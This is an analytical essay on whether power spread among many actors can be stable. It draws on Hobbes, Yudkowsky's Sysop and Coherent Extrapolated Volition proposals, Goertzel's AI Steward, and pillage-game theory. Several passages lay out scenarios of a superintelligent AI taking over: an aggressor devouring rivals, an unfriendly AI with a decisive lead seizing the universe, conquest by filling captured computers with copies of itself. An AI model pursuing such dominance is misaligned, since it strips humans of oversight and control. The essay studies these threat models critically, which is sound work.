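# One dominant actor or many: whether shared power can be stable

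## What the question is, and Hobbes's early answer

Political philosophers have long disagreed about whether several powerful parties can coexist safely, or whether peace needs one party strong enough to overrule the rest. For most of its history, the question concerned individuals, kings and states. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have taken it up again because AI could make one company or government far stronger than its rivals, or make everybody far stronger at once.

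One argument for a single ruling power has three steps. People whose abilities keep growing without limit come to hold great power. Once many people do, each can do terrible harm to the others, and nobody is safe. So lasting safety requires one actor able to stop all the others.

The first two steps are claims of fact, and history or a good model can count for or against them. The last step depends on two more claims of fact, that no arrangement among many holders keeps them safe and that the one actor would itself be safe to live under. Even if all these claims are true, whether the world ought to have such an actor depends on how much freedom safety is worth, which is a moral judgement. The argument also starts from a moral judgement, because it assumes that people will be free to grow. A society could forbid growth instead, but whoever enforced the ban would have to be stronger than anyone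 tempted to break it, and would be much like the single strong actor in the conclusion.

### The main terms

Power is the ability to bring about what one wants, including against others' resistance. Stead and Hobbs use almost the same wording in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), adapting it from the sociologist Max Weber. The definition combines "power to", the ability to do things oneself, with "power over", the ability to make others comply or to harm them. Theorists often separate the two. *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, associates Weber with "power over" and Hannah Arendt and Thomas Hobbes with "power to". Some theorists treat "power over" as one kind of "power to", the capacity to impose one's will. Others, including Hanna Pitkin, think the word has two meanings that a single account should not try to merge.

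The three-step argument doesn't depend on settling that dispute, because it needs a causal link between the two kinds of power. Growth in ability gives people "power to", while the danger in the second step comes from "power over". A farmer who learns to divert a river can water her own fields, but she can also flood the farm downstream, though her neighbour may be able to build a dyke. How much "power to" turns into "power over" depends on what the neighbours can do to protect themselves.

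A dominant actor is a person, group, state or AI that no other actor or coalition can successfully resist. The strongest state on a continent is therefore not dominant if the others could beat it together. A unipolar world has one dominant actor, while a multipolar world has several actors, none of which can subdue the rest. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. Hoffman's *Paths to singleton* quotes an early version of the idea from the mathematician I. J. Good, in which a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, which could then design better ones still. Such a machine, or whoever controlled it, might become a dominant actor.

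A distribution of power is stable if no actor or coalition can both profitably and successfully overturn it. People often mean different things by "stable". They may mean that nobody can overturn the division, because every attack would fail. They may mean that nobody wants to, because an attacker would lose more than he gained or because nobody has a quarrel. Or they may mean that the division will survive accidents and technical change. The definition used here covers only deliberate attack under present conditions. Lasting safety also requires the third kind of stability, because a balance that no sane ruler would attack today can still break next year, when an officer misreads a radar screen or an engineer finds a cheaper weapon.

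It also requires more of a unipolar world. Hoffman treats a singleton (Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level) as always stable once it exists, because it would have the motive and the means to suppress every rival. That is a good reason to think no rival could overturn it, but a much weaker reason to think it would survive its own mistakes or keep its original aims.

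### From insecurity to the sovereign

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the best-known early version of the argument in *Leviathan* (1651), after living through the political collapse that led to the English Civil War. He asks what life would be like without government and concludes that people should submit to a ruler with undivided and unlimited power. In chapter 10, he defines power broadly as a person's "present means, to obtain some future apparent Good" (reprinted in the teaching text *Hobbes on Power*). This includes friends and reputation as well as strength.

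In chapter 11, *Of the Difference of Manners*, Hobbes attributes to all mankind a restless desire for "power after power" that ends only in death. His main reason is that a person cannot be sure of keeping the means to live well that he already has unless he acquires more. People do not always hope for greater pleasure, and many would be content with moderate power. Kings also seek more power to secure what they have, through laws at home and wars abroad. For Hobbes, then, insecurity leads to the pursuit of power, whereas in the modern three-step argument people grow for reasons of their own and insecurity follows. If someone could guarantee people what they already have, Hobbes's main reason for the endless pursuit would disappear, but people who wanted to grow for growth's sake would carry on.

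Hobbes had earlier defined the power people seek as purely relative. Field (2014), in *Hobbes and the Question of Power*, quotes a line from *The Elements of Law* (1640) in which power is only "the excess of the power of one above that of another". Field gives the example of a race for an apple, in which the slower runner's speed gets him nothing. Taken strictly, this definition would mean that equal growth makes nobody more powerful, since the same runner would still win the apple if both doubled their speed. Field shows that Hobbes did not keep to this usage and mostly used "power" to mean the faculties themselves. Relative power still matters, though, wherever two people want the same thing.

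Chapter 13, *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, explains how conflict arises. People are roughly equal in ability, so they have roughly equal hopes of getting what they want. When two of them want something they cannot both enjoy, they become enemies. Someone who plants and builds on good land must expect others to join forces and take it from him, along with his life or liberty, and the new occupant is then in the same danger. Because everyone can foresee this, Hobbes writes, the most reasonable protection is "anticipation", which means mastering other people, by force or trickery, until no remaining power is great enough to be a threat.

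That stopping point is close to the definition of a dominant actor. Each person in Hobbes's state of nature is trying to become one, but because people are roughly equal, nobody succeeds. Some people enjoy conquest and pursue it beyond what their safety requires, so those who would happily stay within modest bounds could not survive for long by defence alone. Hobbes counts three causes of quarrel: competition for gain, "diffidence" (distrust), and glory. He defines war broadly, as any period when people are known to be willing to fight, much as bad weather means a run of days inclined to rain rather than a single shower.

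In chapter 17, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, Hobbes argues that people cannot end their conflict just by agreeing to stop, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Small defensive groups fail because a few extra fighters on either side are enough to win, which tempts someone to attack. Large groups fail if members each follow their own judgement, because they get in each other's way. Temporary alliances break up after winning their war. Hobbes thinks bees and ants manage without a ruler because their private good is the same as the common good. Hoffman similarly assumes that AIs with identical goals would coordinate so well that we can count them as a single agent.

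Hobbes concludes that everyone must confer their power on one man or one assembly, each on condition that the others do the same. He calls the holder the sovereign. Since the sovereign can be an assembly, his argument requires one final decision-maker, who need not be a single person. A sovereign can also arise by conquest, which Hobbes considers equally valid.

One remark in chapter 17 points the other way. Hobbes says that the number of people needed for security is not fixed, and that a group is large enough when its enemy's odds of winning are not so plainly good as to move him to attack. This is already a theory of deterrence. It implies that separate groups might be safe from one another as long as attack looks unpromising, though Hobbes questions how long that lasts.

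### The ruler and the name of tyrant

Hobbes insists that nobody may divide or limit the sovereign's authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes’s Moral and Political Philosophy* reconstructs his argument as a regress. If the ruler's power has limits, someone must judge whether the ruler has overstepped them. If each subject judges, factions form and may fight. If a higher body judges, either that body has limits too and the problem returns, or it has none and is the real sovereign.

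Hobbes's absolute monarch would be a dictator, however kindly he ruled, if dictatorship means rule by a person or small group whom the ruled can neither hold to account nor remove. His sovereign assembly of all the people would not fit that definition. In chapter 19, *Of the Several Kinds of Commonwealth by Institution*, Hobbes argues that "tyranny" is no separate form of government, only the name that discontented people give to monarchy, as they call aristocracy "oligarchy" when it displeases them. That argument doesn't affect the definition of dictatorship used here, because whether the ruled can remove a ruler depends on their institutions, whether or not they like him.

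Hobbes argues that a monarch can be trusted because a king's riches and security come only from his subjects' riches and strength, so his private interest coincides with theirs. He concedes that a king can strip a subject of everything to enrich a favourite, and calls this a great and unavoidable drawback, but replies that assemblies do it too. His argument works only while the ruler needs his subjects. Stead and Hobbs point out that people have historically kept a stake in their institutions because others needed their labour and military service, and that automation could end this. A ruler whose machines did the work and the fighting could be rich and secure even if his subjects were poor and weak. John Locke, writing a generation after Hobbes, preferred the state of nature to the arbitrary power of an absolute sovereign.

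Hobbes also spends many pages of chapter 19 on succession, because when a monarch dies without an heir or a known way of choosing one, his subjects fall back into war. He calls the remedy, a settled order of succession, an "artificial eternity of life". So even in the founding argument for a single ruler, concentrating power leaves part of the stability problem unsolved.

### The premise about equality

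All of this rests on Hobbes's observation, at the start of chapter 13, that the weakest person is strong enough to kill the strongest, by secret plotting or by joining with others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the underlying assumption: people are similar enough that no one is invulnerable or can expect to dominate. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart makes the same point in *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), and adds that even the strongest must sleep. Hart stresses that such facts are contingent. Some animals have shells that make them nearly immune to attack by their own kind, and if humans were no longer vulnerable to each other, one obvious reason for the rule against killing would vanish.

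Equality alone, then, does not make people unsafe. Two people in impenetrable armour are equal and have little to fear from each other. Hobbes's argument also requires that attack be easy. If defence became easy, people could survive by only defending themselves and would have no need to strike first. They would still compete and take offence, but their quarrels would rarely kill them. The three-step argument would fail at its second step no matter how capable everyone became.

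Unlimited growth could also make attack easier than defence. If everyone grew at about the same rate, Hobbes's reasoning would apply more strongly, since each person could destroy more and a single mistake would do more harm. If some grew much faster than others, the outcome would be different, and Hobbes himself describes it. In chapter 31, *Of the Kingdome of God by Nature*, he bases God's right to rule on God's irresistible power, and remarks that any man with such power could have ruled everyone at his own discretion. He would have needed no covenant. Hoffman describes how AI might bring this about. Today the strong do not take everything from the weak because conquest takes a lot of resources and because the most valuable thing to seize is often the other person, who is much less useful once enslaved. An AI far ahead of each rival might conquer them one after another using few resources,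 and then fill the captured computers with copies of itself.

Hobbes's sovereign is weaker than a fully dominant actor. As Field explains, the sovereign has no overwhelming strength as an individual. Soldiers, judges and executioners obey because each believes that the others will, and in *Behemoth*, his history of the Civil War, Hobbes wrote that the power of the mighty has "no foundation but in the opinion and belief of the people". If enough of them change their minds together, the sovereign falls. A fully dominant actor would not depend on people's beliefs in this way, so Hobbes's case for his sovereign does not apply to it without further argument.

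Hobbes does not extend his argument to call for a sovereign over kings, so he leaves the world multipolar. He notes in chapter 13 that kings have no common power above them and face each other like gladiators, with forts, guns and spies along their frontiers. But in doing so they protect their subjects' industry, so the result is not the misery that individuals suffer when they have no ruler. A kingdom is also harder to destroy than a man, since it does not sleep and can survive losing a battle.

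Scholars still dispute what drives the conflict among individuals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some readers blame short-sightedness and others blame the passions of a proud few. Others see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by striking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither struck. Greater intelligence might correct short-sightedness, but it would not resolve a prisoner's dilemma, because the players already reason correctly.

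The cases below are about whether great power in many hands makes everyone unsafe. They start with a 2001 proposal for one guarantor over a world of growing minds, then cover formal models, ancient China, early modern Europe and the nuclear powers. Others are about how large a lead in AI would let one actor take lasting control of the world, and how a small group might use AI to seize a state. The last ones are about whether a world with a dominant actor would have to be a dictatorship.

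## Yudkowsky's 2001 proposal: unlimited growth for everyone under one system

In 2001 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published a long design for a "Friendly" AI, one that would stay benevolent while rewriting itself to become far more intelligent than people. Most of the text deals with engineering, but near the end he describes the world he hoped such an AI would bring about and explains why he expected that world to run on one system instead of many independent ones.

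In Yudkowsky's proposal, people grow because growth is good, rather than from Hobbes's fear of losing what they have. He imagined every human being, and any new beings they create, growing without limit in intelligence, strength of personality and lifespan. He saw no ethical or physical barrier that would keep humanity as it is. Taking part would be voluntary, and people who preferred to remain human could stay on Earth. He borrowed the word "pedestrians" for them, since pedestrians are slow but still have rights, including the right not to be run over. The rest of his argument is largely about who would protect those rights.

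### How growth turns into power

A growing mind gains power partly because it gains knowledge. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI works out how proteins fold. It could then design molecular machines, order the DNA from one commercial laboratory and have another turn it into protein. Its purely intellectual advance would give it new control over matter as soon as the laboratories delivered. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction of protein structures in 2020, but molecular factories did not follow in the next few years. Laboratory and factory work can delay the step from knowledge to power for longer than Yudkowsky assumed.

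A mind that thinks a thousand times faster than its neighbour also gets about six weeks of thought for each of the neighbour's hours. A bigger mind needs more matter for its hardware and energy. Yudkowsky suggested offering each of the six billion people then alive an equal share of the solar system. Including the Sun, each share would be about 3 × 10²⁰ kilograms, somewhat more than the mass of Vesta, one of the largest asteroids. The owner could build computers from this matter or attack someone else's planet by dropping pieces of it there.

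Anyone who can run minds as software can also copy them. Yudkowsky noted that people might copy themselves into poverty within seconds, and proposed that whoever creates a new citizen should have to give that citizen a minimum amount of computing power. Copying would also let someone create an army or a population of victims.

Growth may require power as well as bring it, because someone has to secure the matter people grow into and keep others from interfering. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Singletons Rule OK*, imagines many minds with "root permissions on matter", a phrase from computing, where the root account can change anything on the machine. He argues that if any of them could attack any other, they would devote enormous resources to defence and deterrence. Without a central system of property rights, they would also race to seize whatever nobody owned yet, which is Hobbes's "anticipation"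 on a larger scale.

A guarantor who reliably protected people's holdings could remove this need for power, but people could still hurt each other, because that ability comes with growth.

### The deck of cards

Yudkowsky makes his case by criticising Greg Egan's science fiction novel *Diaspora*. Most people in the novel have become software and live in "polises", computers a few metres across that hold trillions of minds or more. The polises coexist without a ruler, and Yudkowsky complains that Egan never explains why they stay at peace. Everyone is free, immortal and rich, but a single aggressor could still start a war. Yudkowsky points out that weapons advanced faster than defences in the twentieth century, and that no shield can withstand a direct hit from a nuclear weapon, but he thinks either attack or defence might win at the limit of technology.

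Yudkowsky considers what would happen if every AI that reached superintelligence founded its own polis, with its own idea of what being friendly means. He imagines fifteen such AIs in sequence. Twelve are good, and two are "evil solipsists", which do their evil in private. The last is an aggressor, which devours everyone in the solar system not already protected by the impregnable defences of an older superintelligence. He compares this to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up.

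Adding new superintelligences is like drawing cards from a deck when each card is put back and the deck reshuffled before the next draw. The ace of spades may not appear for a long time, even after fifty-two draws, but the chance of having avoided it falls with every draw. If each new power independently has the same probability p of being an aggressor, and nobody can stop an aggressor, then avoiding disaster requires all n newcomers to be harmless. Independent probabilities multiply, so the chance of that is (1 − p)ⁿ.

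Yudkowsky gave no value for p, and nobody knows it. If p is 1%, the chance of no disaster drops below one half at the 69th newcomer, and is about 37% after 100 and 5% after 300. Making each AI twice as safe doubles the number of newcomers the world can expect to survive, but the chance of no disaster still falls with each new one.

Now let the other powers stop a share s of the aggressors. Each newcomer's chance of causing a disaster falls to p(1 − s), and the chance of no disaster becomes (1 − p(1 − s))ⁿ. With p still at 1%:

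| Share of aggressors that the others stop | 100 newcomers | 300 newcomers | 1,000 newcomers | 10,000 newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 5% | under 0.01% | practically zero |
| 90% | 90% | 74% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 37% |

Policing that stops nine aggressors in ten delays disaster tenfold. But if that share stays fixed below 100% and newcomers keep arriving, the chance of avoiding disaster still shrinks towards zero. Disaster is no longer certain if protection keeps improving fast enough, so much depends on whether defenders learn faster than newcomers arrive. For example, if the risk from each newcomer started at 1% and halved after every hundred arrivals, the chance of avoiding disaster would never fall below about 13%, which is poor but not zero.

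The result also depends on whether the newcomers are independent. AIs that share a design or a training method would tend to be good or bad together. Suppose the shared design has even odds of containing a certain flaw, and p is 2% if it does and zero if it does not. The average is still 1%, but the chance of no disaster after 300 newcomers rises from 5% to about 50%. Nearly all of that 50% comes from the case where the design has no flaw. If it has the flaw, disaster is almost certain and there may be several aggressors.

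The calculation also treats a single disaster as final. If the other powers could defeat an aggressor and rebuild, the share of time the world spent in disaster would matter more than the chance of avoiding disaster forever. If one in every hundred arrivals on average were an aggressor, and recovery took as long as five more arrivals, the world would be in trouble about 5% of the time. Cities withstand murderers in a slightly similar way, because one murderer can kill only a limited number of people before the police arrive.

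It is also not obvious that the newest power would be unstoppable. In the sequence of events Yudkowsky describes, the older AIs survive behind their defences, and the victims are people without such protection. So the newcomer does not overthrow the established powers. The danger is that everyone else depends on those powers for protection.

A single guarantor could go wrong, just as any other actor could. If each actor has a 1% chance of doing so, having one is much safer than having 300, which is the main attraction of a single guarantor. But a guarantor that keeps rewriting itself, or has to last for thousands of years, effectively faces a new risk of going wrong again and again. If that risk were 0.1% per year, it would have a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years, and nobody outside it could step in if it failed.

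### The hell polis

If every polis instead had defences that no attacker could break, Yudkowsky thought this would create an even worse moral problem. A ruling class in one polis might create countless trillions of conscious beings and torture them, and outsiders could do nothing to stop this "hell polis".

Together, the two arguments are meant to rebut the case for independence whether attack or defence is stronger. An aggressor eventually destroys the others if attack is stronger, and nobody can rescue the victims of a cruel power if defence is.

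The hell polis gives no support, however, to the claim that great power in many hands makes everyone unsafe. Nobody outside it is in danger. The people at risk are those whom the powerful create or hold captive, and whether their suffering justifies a power able to enter every polis is a moral question. For the outsiders, good defences might be enough. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, considers how competition could push the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He thinks that a strong advantage for defence could in principle stop this, and so could a world government or strong coordination among many parties. (A 2026 debate, covered below, is partly about giving everyone such defences.)

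In a middle case, a polis can hold out against one attacker but not against a hundred. In the comments on *Singletons Rule OK*, one reader suggested that a torturer's hundred neighbours could force him to stop by pointing enormous lasers at him. Yudkowsky doubted that lasers would work, but his more important objection was that the neighbours would not know about the torture, because nobody can detect tortured minds from the light of a planet's surface. The reader answered that a healthy society could produce verifiable accounts of roughly what it uses its resources for, and that building a torture chamber the size of a solar system would involve subcontractors or leave other traces.

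Another commenter asked why the neighbours would punish a torturer, since doing so uses up resources and long competition might have left only minds that use none for the sake of strangers. The first reader replied that the punishers could recover some of those resources by seizing part of the torturer's property.

I think the reader had found a real gap, but to fill it, the neighbours would need inspectors inside every polis and enough combined force to overrule any member. No single member would have to be dominant. A lone polis would have roughly as little privacy as under a single guarantor, though its inspectors would also have to submit to inspection.

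### The Sysop

Yudkowsky proposed an AI he called the "Sysop", short for "system operator", the person who runs a shared computer. He described it as "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". It would act as an operating system for all the matter in the solar system, and later for all of human space.

The Sysop would manage matter much as a well-designed operating system manages a shared computer, preventing one user's program from overwriting another's memory without restricting what either user writes. People could ask it for almost anything, including an upgrade to superintelligence. It would refuse to kill someone for them, give them more than their share of resources, or upload or upgrade anyone who had not agreed to it. Different communities could live under their own rules on top of the system, but the Sysop would intervene if one tried to create a conscious being and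 abuse it. It would keep an unobtrusive presence on Earth, mainly to stop anyone from using a home computer to simulate conscious beings and torture them.

Yudkowsky insisted that omnipotence does not imply meddling. Someone who disliked the Sysop might never notice it. He could do whatever he liked with the matter he owned, and would get an "illegal operation" error only if he started building, say, a laser to fire at a neighbour's home. Yudkowsky admitted that this picture sounds like a child's fantasy, but it does separate how much a guarantor can do from how often it acts. (Whether it would be a dictator even if it hardly ever acted is a question for the section on Bostrom's singleton.)

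To interfere only with torturers, the Sysop would still have to know what goes on inside every computer large enough to run a mind. It would also need a definition of coercion that covers persuasion, since a vastly smarter mind might talk someone out of their share of the solar system without using force. People's growth would have a limit too, because they could become as intelligent as they liked but never powerful enough, alone or together, to take over the system that protects everyone else.

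### What would count against it

Yudkowsky did not treat the Sysop as good in itself. He thought the programmers should not even decide whether to have one. The AI would choose whatever arrangement its moral principles and the facts supported, and he merely predicted that it would choose a Sysop. He would have dropped the prediction if someone had shown that the deck-of-cards and hell-polis problems did not exist, or that a Sysop would not solve them. He also listed claims that, if true, would lead the AI to set up many independent civilisations instead:

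- No single entity can be trusted with power.
- It is unsafe to put all one's eggs in one basket.
- It is morally unacceptable to impose any one underlying moral rule, including this one.
- People who simply hate Sysops would be more frustrated than the people in hell polises.

He called all of these factual statements. The claim about eggs in one basket is factual, and the repeated draws above show why it is serious. But no observation could settle whether imposing a moral rule is acceptable, and comparing one group's frustration with another's torture requires a value judgement. An AI choosing between a Sysop and many civilisations would therefore need the right values as well as the right facts.

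Yudkowsky argued that humans abuse power because ancestors who did so left more descendants, and that a mind with a different origin need not share the tendency. He said that his case for letting the AI gain power as fast as possible depended on this claim. In 2008, when a commenter brought up Lord Acton's dictum that power corrupts, Yudkowsky replied that the dictum was about humans.

This may be right about corruption, but an AI whose goals were wrong from the start could be dangerous without ever being corrupted. In the same 2008 exchange, Yudkowsky himself argued that an AI with unfriendly goals and a decisive lead would take over the universe instead of trading, because it would get far more of whatever it wanted that way.

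The economist Robin Hanson (2008), in *Total Tech Wars*, worried more about how the world would get to a single guarantor. He argued that most conflicts today happen within systems of peace and property, where the winners rarely do the losers much harm, but that anyone can turn a technology into a fight for everything just by expecting others to treat it that way. A project's announcement that its AI will take over the world sounded to him like a declaration of total war on everyone else. He did not rule out wanting a singleton if people could choose what kind they got. Yudkowsky answered that he was writing a computer program and attacking nobody, and that the technology itself might let one party take everything, however people described it.

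That answer doesn't resolve Hanson's objection, because rivals would respond to the plan whatever the programmer intended. Even if the Sysop would make everyone safe once it existed, a frightened government that saw it nearing completion would have a reason to strike first.

### Could growth be harmless?

If people could grow without becoming dangerous, nobody would need a guarantor. They might do this by growing inwardly, in understanding, taste or self-control. Some inward growth is surely harmless, such as a composer getting better for ten thousand years. But it is hard to separate safe subjects from dangerous ones. Mathematics seems as inward as music, yet a good enough mathematician might break the codes that protect her neighbours' property.

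People could also keep their growth within their own domains. Goertzel (2004), in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, imagines a universe in which every mind chooses to live alone in a simulated world, so that their wishes never clash. This would work if they all stayed there and if nobody in the simulations could suffer. The hell polis is what happens when someone's private domain has other people in it. Someone could also grow powerful in his own domain and then decide to leave it.

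Goertzel, an AI researcher, saw two serious options for the future. In the first, "AI Buddha", people would build an AI that repeatedly improves itself and tries to increase happiness, growth and choice, a principle he named Voluntary Joyous Growth. By growth he meant an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. The second, "AI Big Brother" or the "Singularity Steward", would be an AI ruler whose main goal is stability. It would be only somewhat smarter than humans and would not try to improve itself. It would study huge amounts of surveillance data, and perhaps scan people's brains as they think, to stop anyone from building dangerous technology. In extreme cases it might alter the brains of rebellious AI researchers.

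Goertzel nevertheless thought life under the Steward could be close to a utopia, with small city-states for like-minded people, no poverty, and spectacular growth in safe directions such as mathematics, music and art. He doubted that anyone would build the Steward for such good reasons, because he thought the most likely builder was a power bloc pursuing its own interests.

Goertzel tentatively preferred Voluntary Joyous Growth, provided research with simpler AIs came first. If that research suggested that self-improving AI tends to become megalomaniac, he would build the Steward and proceed slowly. His preferred option would also put the pedestrians at risk. When two beings' wishes conflict, it favours whichever choice adds more to happiness and growth, and granting a human's wish to be left alone will not often add more. He admitted that he did not think anyone could easily guarantee people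 the chance to go on living on Earth as before.

Goertzel offered either growth without a firm guarantee or a guarantee with limits on growth, while Yudkowsky's Sysop was supposed to provide both unlimited growth and a firm guarantee. They disagreed mainly about whether a guarantor can remain in control of people who keep getting smarter. Goertzel's Steward avoids the problem by limiting everyone's growth, and he considered a stable AI much easier to build than a self-improving one. Yudkowsky's Sysop has to stay in control as people grow, probably by reaching superintelligence first and keeping control of the matter that everyone else would need to challenge it.

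### Asking humankind instead

Three years after proposing the Sysop, Yudkowsky moved the decision from the AI to humanity. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so giving Fred box A would follow his instructions but not give him what he wants.

Yudkowsky proposed that the first superintelligence should estimate what humankind as a whole would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It would act only where those wishes agree, and would need less agreement to prevent something than to steer people towards a particular future. The result might be a Sysop, some other system or nothing at all, in which case the AI would shut down. He hoped the arrangement would give humanity time to grow up and did not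 expect people to live under it for ever.

The 2004 proposal leaves as much power in one place as the 2001 one, at least at first, but changes who decides how to use it. In 2001 Yudkowsky had expected the AI to prevent "hell polises", where someone creates innocent minds and tortures them. In 2004 he admitted that if most people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to let everyone do anything with their own computers, including this. He refused to write in a ban because he thought a programmer who dictates rights to humanity is taking over the world, and that he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong. He guessed that whatever humanity chose would contain a bill of rights anyway. As a safeguard, he considered a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it.

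Critics asked why each person should not get their own wish. Yudkowsky replied that humanity could move from a collective decision to individual ones but not back, so a mistake in the rules for individuals would be permanent. Those rules would also have to settle from the start who counts as an individual, and what to do about infants, whose present wishes don't include growing into adults. He had once been what he called a "protected memory" libertarian, who would have banned even the slightest touch without consent. By 2004 he was no longer sure, because he thought much of what is valuable in human nature would disappear along with such touches.

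Goertzel had already objected to a similar idea, which was to build on what people wish they were. The answer may depend on how one combines different people's wishes, and most people would want to keep beliefs that he considered harmful, such as belief in God. Extrapolation is supposed to correct mistaken beliefs, but whoever chooses the method of extrapolation has a great deal of influence over the outcome.

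By 2008 Yudkowsky was asking for something broader than a Sysop. In *Singletons Rule OK* he wrote that a good future needs, "if not a singleton", certain stable properties that hold everywhere and prevent a wasteful race for resources and the torture of captives. If no AI could improve quickly enough to take over, he would want uploaded humans to set up a shared constitutional system whose root account answers to a majority vote. Institutions controlled by their own subjects could then guarantee the properties he wanted.

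Yudkowsky also became more cautious about growth. His *Amputation of Destiny* (2008) criticises the Culture, the civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels, where humans live pleasantly under vastly superior AI "Minds" and never become any smarter. He wanted people to grow into such minds themselves, at whatever pace makes for a good life. He also wanted the first superintelligence not to be a person, so that it would not push humans out of the leading role in their own story. A commenter pointed out that among six billion people, someone will want to become such a mind immediately. The guarantor would then have to either hold that person back because the others were not ready, which the commenter thought an odd moral position, or let one human get far ahead of everyone else.

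## Game theory: which divisions of power hold

Hobbes and Yudkowsky argued in prose about powerful parties with nobody above them. Game theorists have built small models of the same situation and can work out exactly which divisions of power last in each model. The models leave out a great deal, but it is easy to change one assumption at a time and see which conclusions depend on it.

### When robbery is free and certain

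James Jordan's *Pillage and Property* (2006) describes anarchy as a "pillage game". A few people hold a fixed amount of wealth, and any group can rob any weaker group. The stronger group always succeeds and loses nothing in the attempt. In the simplest version, a group's power is its total wealth, so a successful robber also becomes stronger. "Wealth" can stand for anything that people both enjoy and fight with, such as the matter that Yudkowsky's growing minds would turn into computers or weapons.

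Suppose the total wealth is 1 and a new allocation is proposed. Some people would gain from the change, some would lose, and those whose shares would stay the same take no part. The new allocation *dominates* the present one if the gainers currently hold more combined wealth than the losers, which means that they are strong enough to force the change.

The *core* contains every allocation that no other allocation dominates. *Spatial Pillage Game* (Jung, 2008) gives a short proof that everyone in a core allocation has nothing, exactly half or everything. If someone has something but less than half, the others together have more than half and can rob him. If someone has more than half but not everything, he can rob the others. So in a core allocation, either one person has everything or two people have half each.

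The core takes no account of what happens after an attack, though a robber who expects to lose his loot may prefer to leave his neighbour alone. The *stable set*, a concept from the founders of game theory, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, allows for this. It is a set of allocations that meets two conditions:

- No allocation in the set dominates another one in the set.
- For every allocation outside the set, some allocation in the set dominates it.

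We can think of these allocations as the ones everyone regards as settled. A group may be able to overturn one by force, but the people who would be better off once the robbing stopped are never stronger than those who would be worse off.

Jordan proved that the game has exactly one stable set when wealth is power. It contains every allocation in which each person has nothing, everything, or a share of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Part of the proof shows that nobody can force a move from one of these allocations to another. Suppose such a move happened. Anyone who gained must have at least doubled their share, because each fraction in the list is twice the next one down. The gainers therefore took at least as much as they already had. The losers lost exactly that amount, and they could not lose more than they had. So the gainers had no more wealth than the losers to begin with, and could not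 have forced the change.

The full proof that every other allocation gives way to one of these is longer, but an example with three people shows how it happens. If each has a third, any two of them together hold two thirds and can rob the third person, which leaves them with half each. That division then holds, because neither can overpower an equal and the third person has nothing left to add to either side.

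In a split of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the large holder is twice as strong as either small one and could rob one of them to reach 3/4. He would then take the last quarter too. The other small holder foresees this, so he defends his neighbour from the start. Together they hold a half, so the large holder cannot beat them and the split holds. This split is in the stable set but not in the core, because it depends entirely on foresight.

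The stability of a 50/25/25 split also depends on the exact numbers. If the largest holder has 51%, he takes everything. If he has 49% and the others have 25.5% each, he and one of them can rob the third and end up with half each. If the holders' wealth grew at different rates, they would pass through the balanced split without staying there.

Four people with a quarter each are safe for a more doubtful reason. Three of them could rob the fourth and have a third each, but two of the three would then rob the other one. If everybody knows who that second victim would be, he sides with the first, and the two pairs are equally strong. Jung's definition of foresight does require all the players to share a single expectation about the future. If nobody knew who would be next, each of the three attackers might expect a two-in-three chance of ending up with half of everything. That is worth a third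 on average, more than the quarter he has.

Distance gives little protection. Jung places the players in separate regions, so a group must gather in one place before it can fight. If the players lack foresight, this changes which outcomes are stable, and with four players in two regions there is no stable set. If they have foresight, the stable divisions are the same as without regions, because attackers can plan to rob one region after another.

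### How strength adds up

These results assume that a group's power is the sum of its members' wealth, and other rules give different results. Rowat and Kerber (2014), in *Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games*, consider a rule under which a group's power is the sum of the square roots of its members' wealth. Large fortunes then give less power per coin, so the richest member can hold more without overpowering the other two, and the balanced three-way split moves from 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 to 2/3, 1/6, 1/6.

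The number of people on a side might also matter more than their wealth. If each person adds more power than all the wealth in the world, two people with nothing can rob someone who owns everything, so no single actor can dominate. This is close to Hobbes's premise that the weakest can kill the strongest by joining with others. With three people, the only stable outcomes are those in which two share everything equally and the third has nothing. *Stable sets in majority pillage games* (2015) proves that in a similar game with any even number of players from four up, no stable set treats everyone alike.

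At the other extreme, suppose a group is only as strong as its richest member, as when each side sends out a champion. Rowat and Kerber report that an equal division then holds among any number of people. Three equals, for example, are safe because two of them together are no stronger than the third. Many equal holders of power therefore endanger each other mainly when they can combine their strength to attack.

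What bystanders do also matters. *Majority rule with dollar voting* (Jordan 2003) analyses a game in which a group needs more than half of all the wealth before it can take anything. If one person has exactly half, nobody can form a majority without him, so he protects everyone else, however unequal they are. In the 2006 game, he would stand by while someone with 30% robbed someone with 20%.

Most of these games treat people as identical apart from their wealth. In *Pillage games with multiple stable sets*, MacKenzie, Kerber and Rowat (2015) drop that assumption and construct games in which n players have as many as 2^((n−1)/3) different stable sets, or 16 with 13 players. The players' strength does not determine which stable set they end up with, so their safety may depend on which outcomes they have come to regard as settled.

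### Purges among people of fixed strength

A robber in Jordan's game can make his partners stronger by sharing the loot. In *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006) instead study groups in which each member has a fixed amount of power that nobody else can take, as a general might have his own loyal troops. The model, which they published in 2008 as *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, is meant for juntas and other ruling groups whose members have no institutions to protect them.

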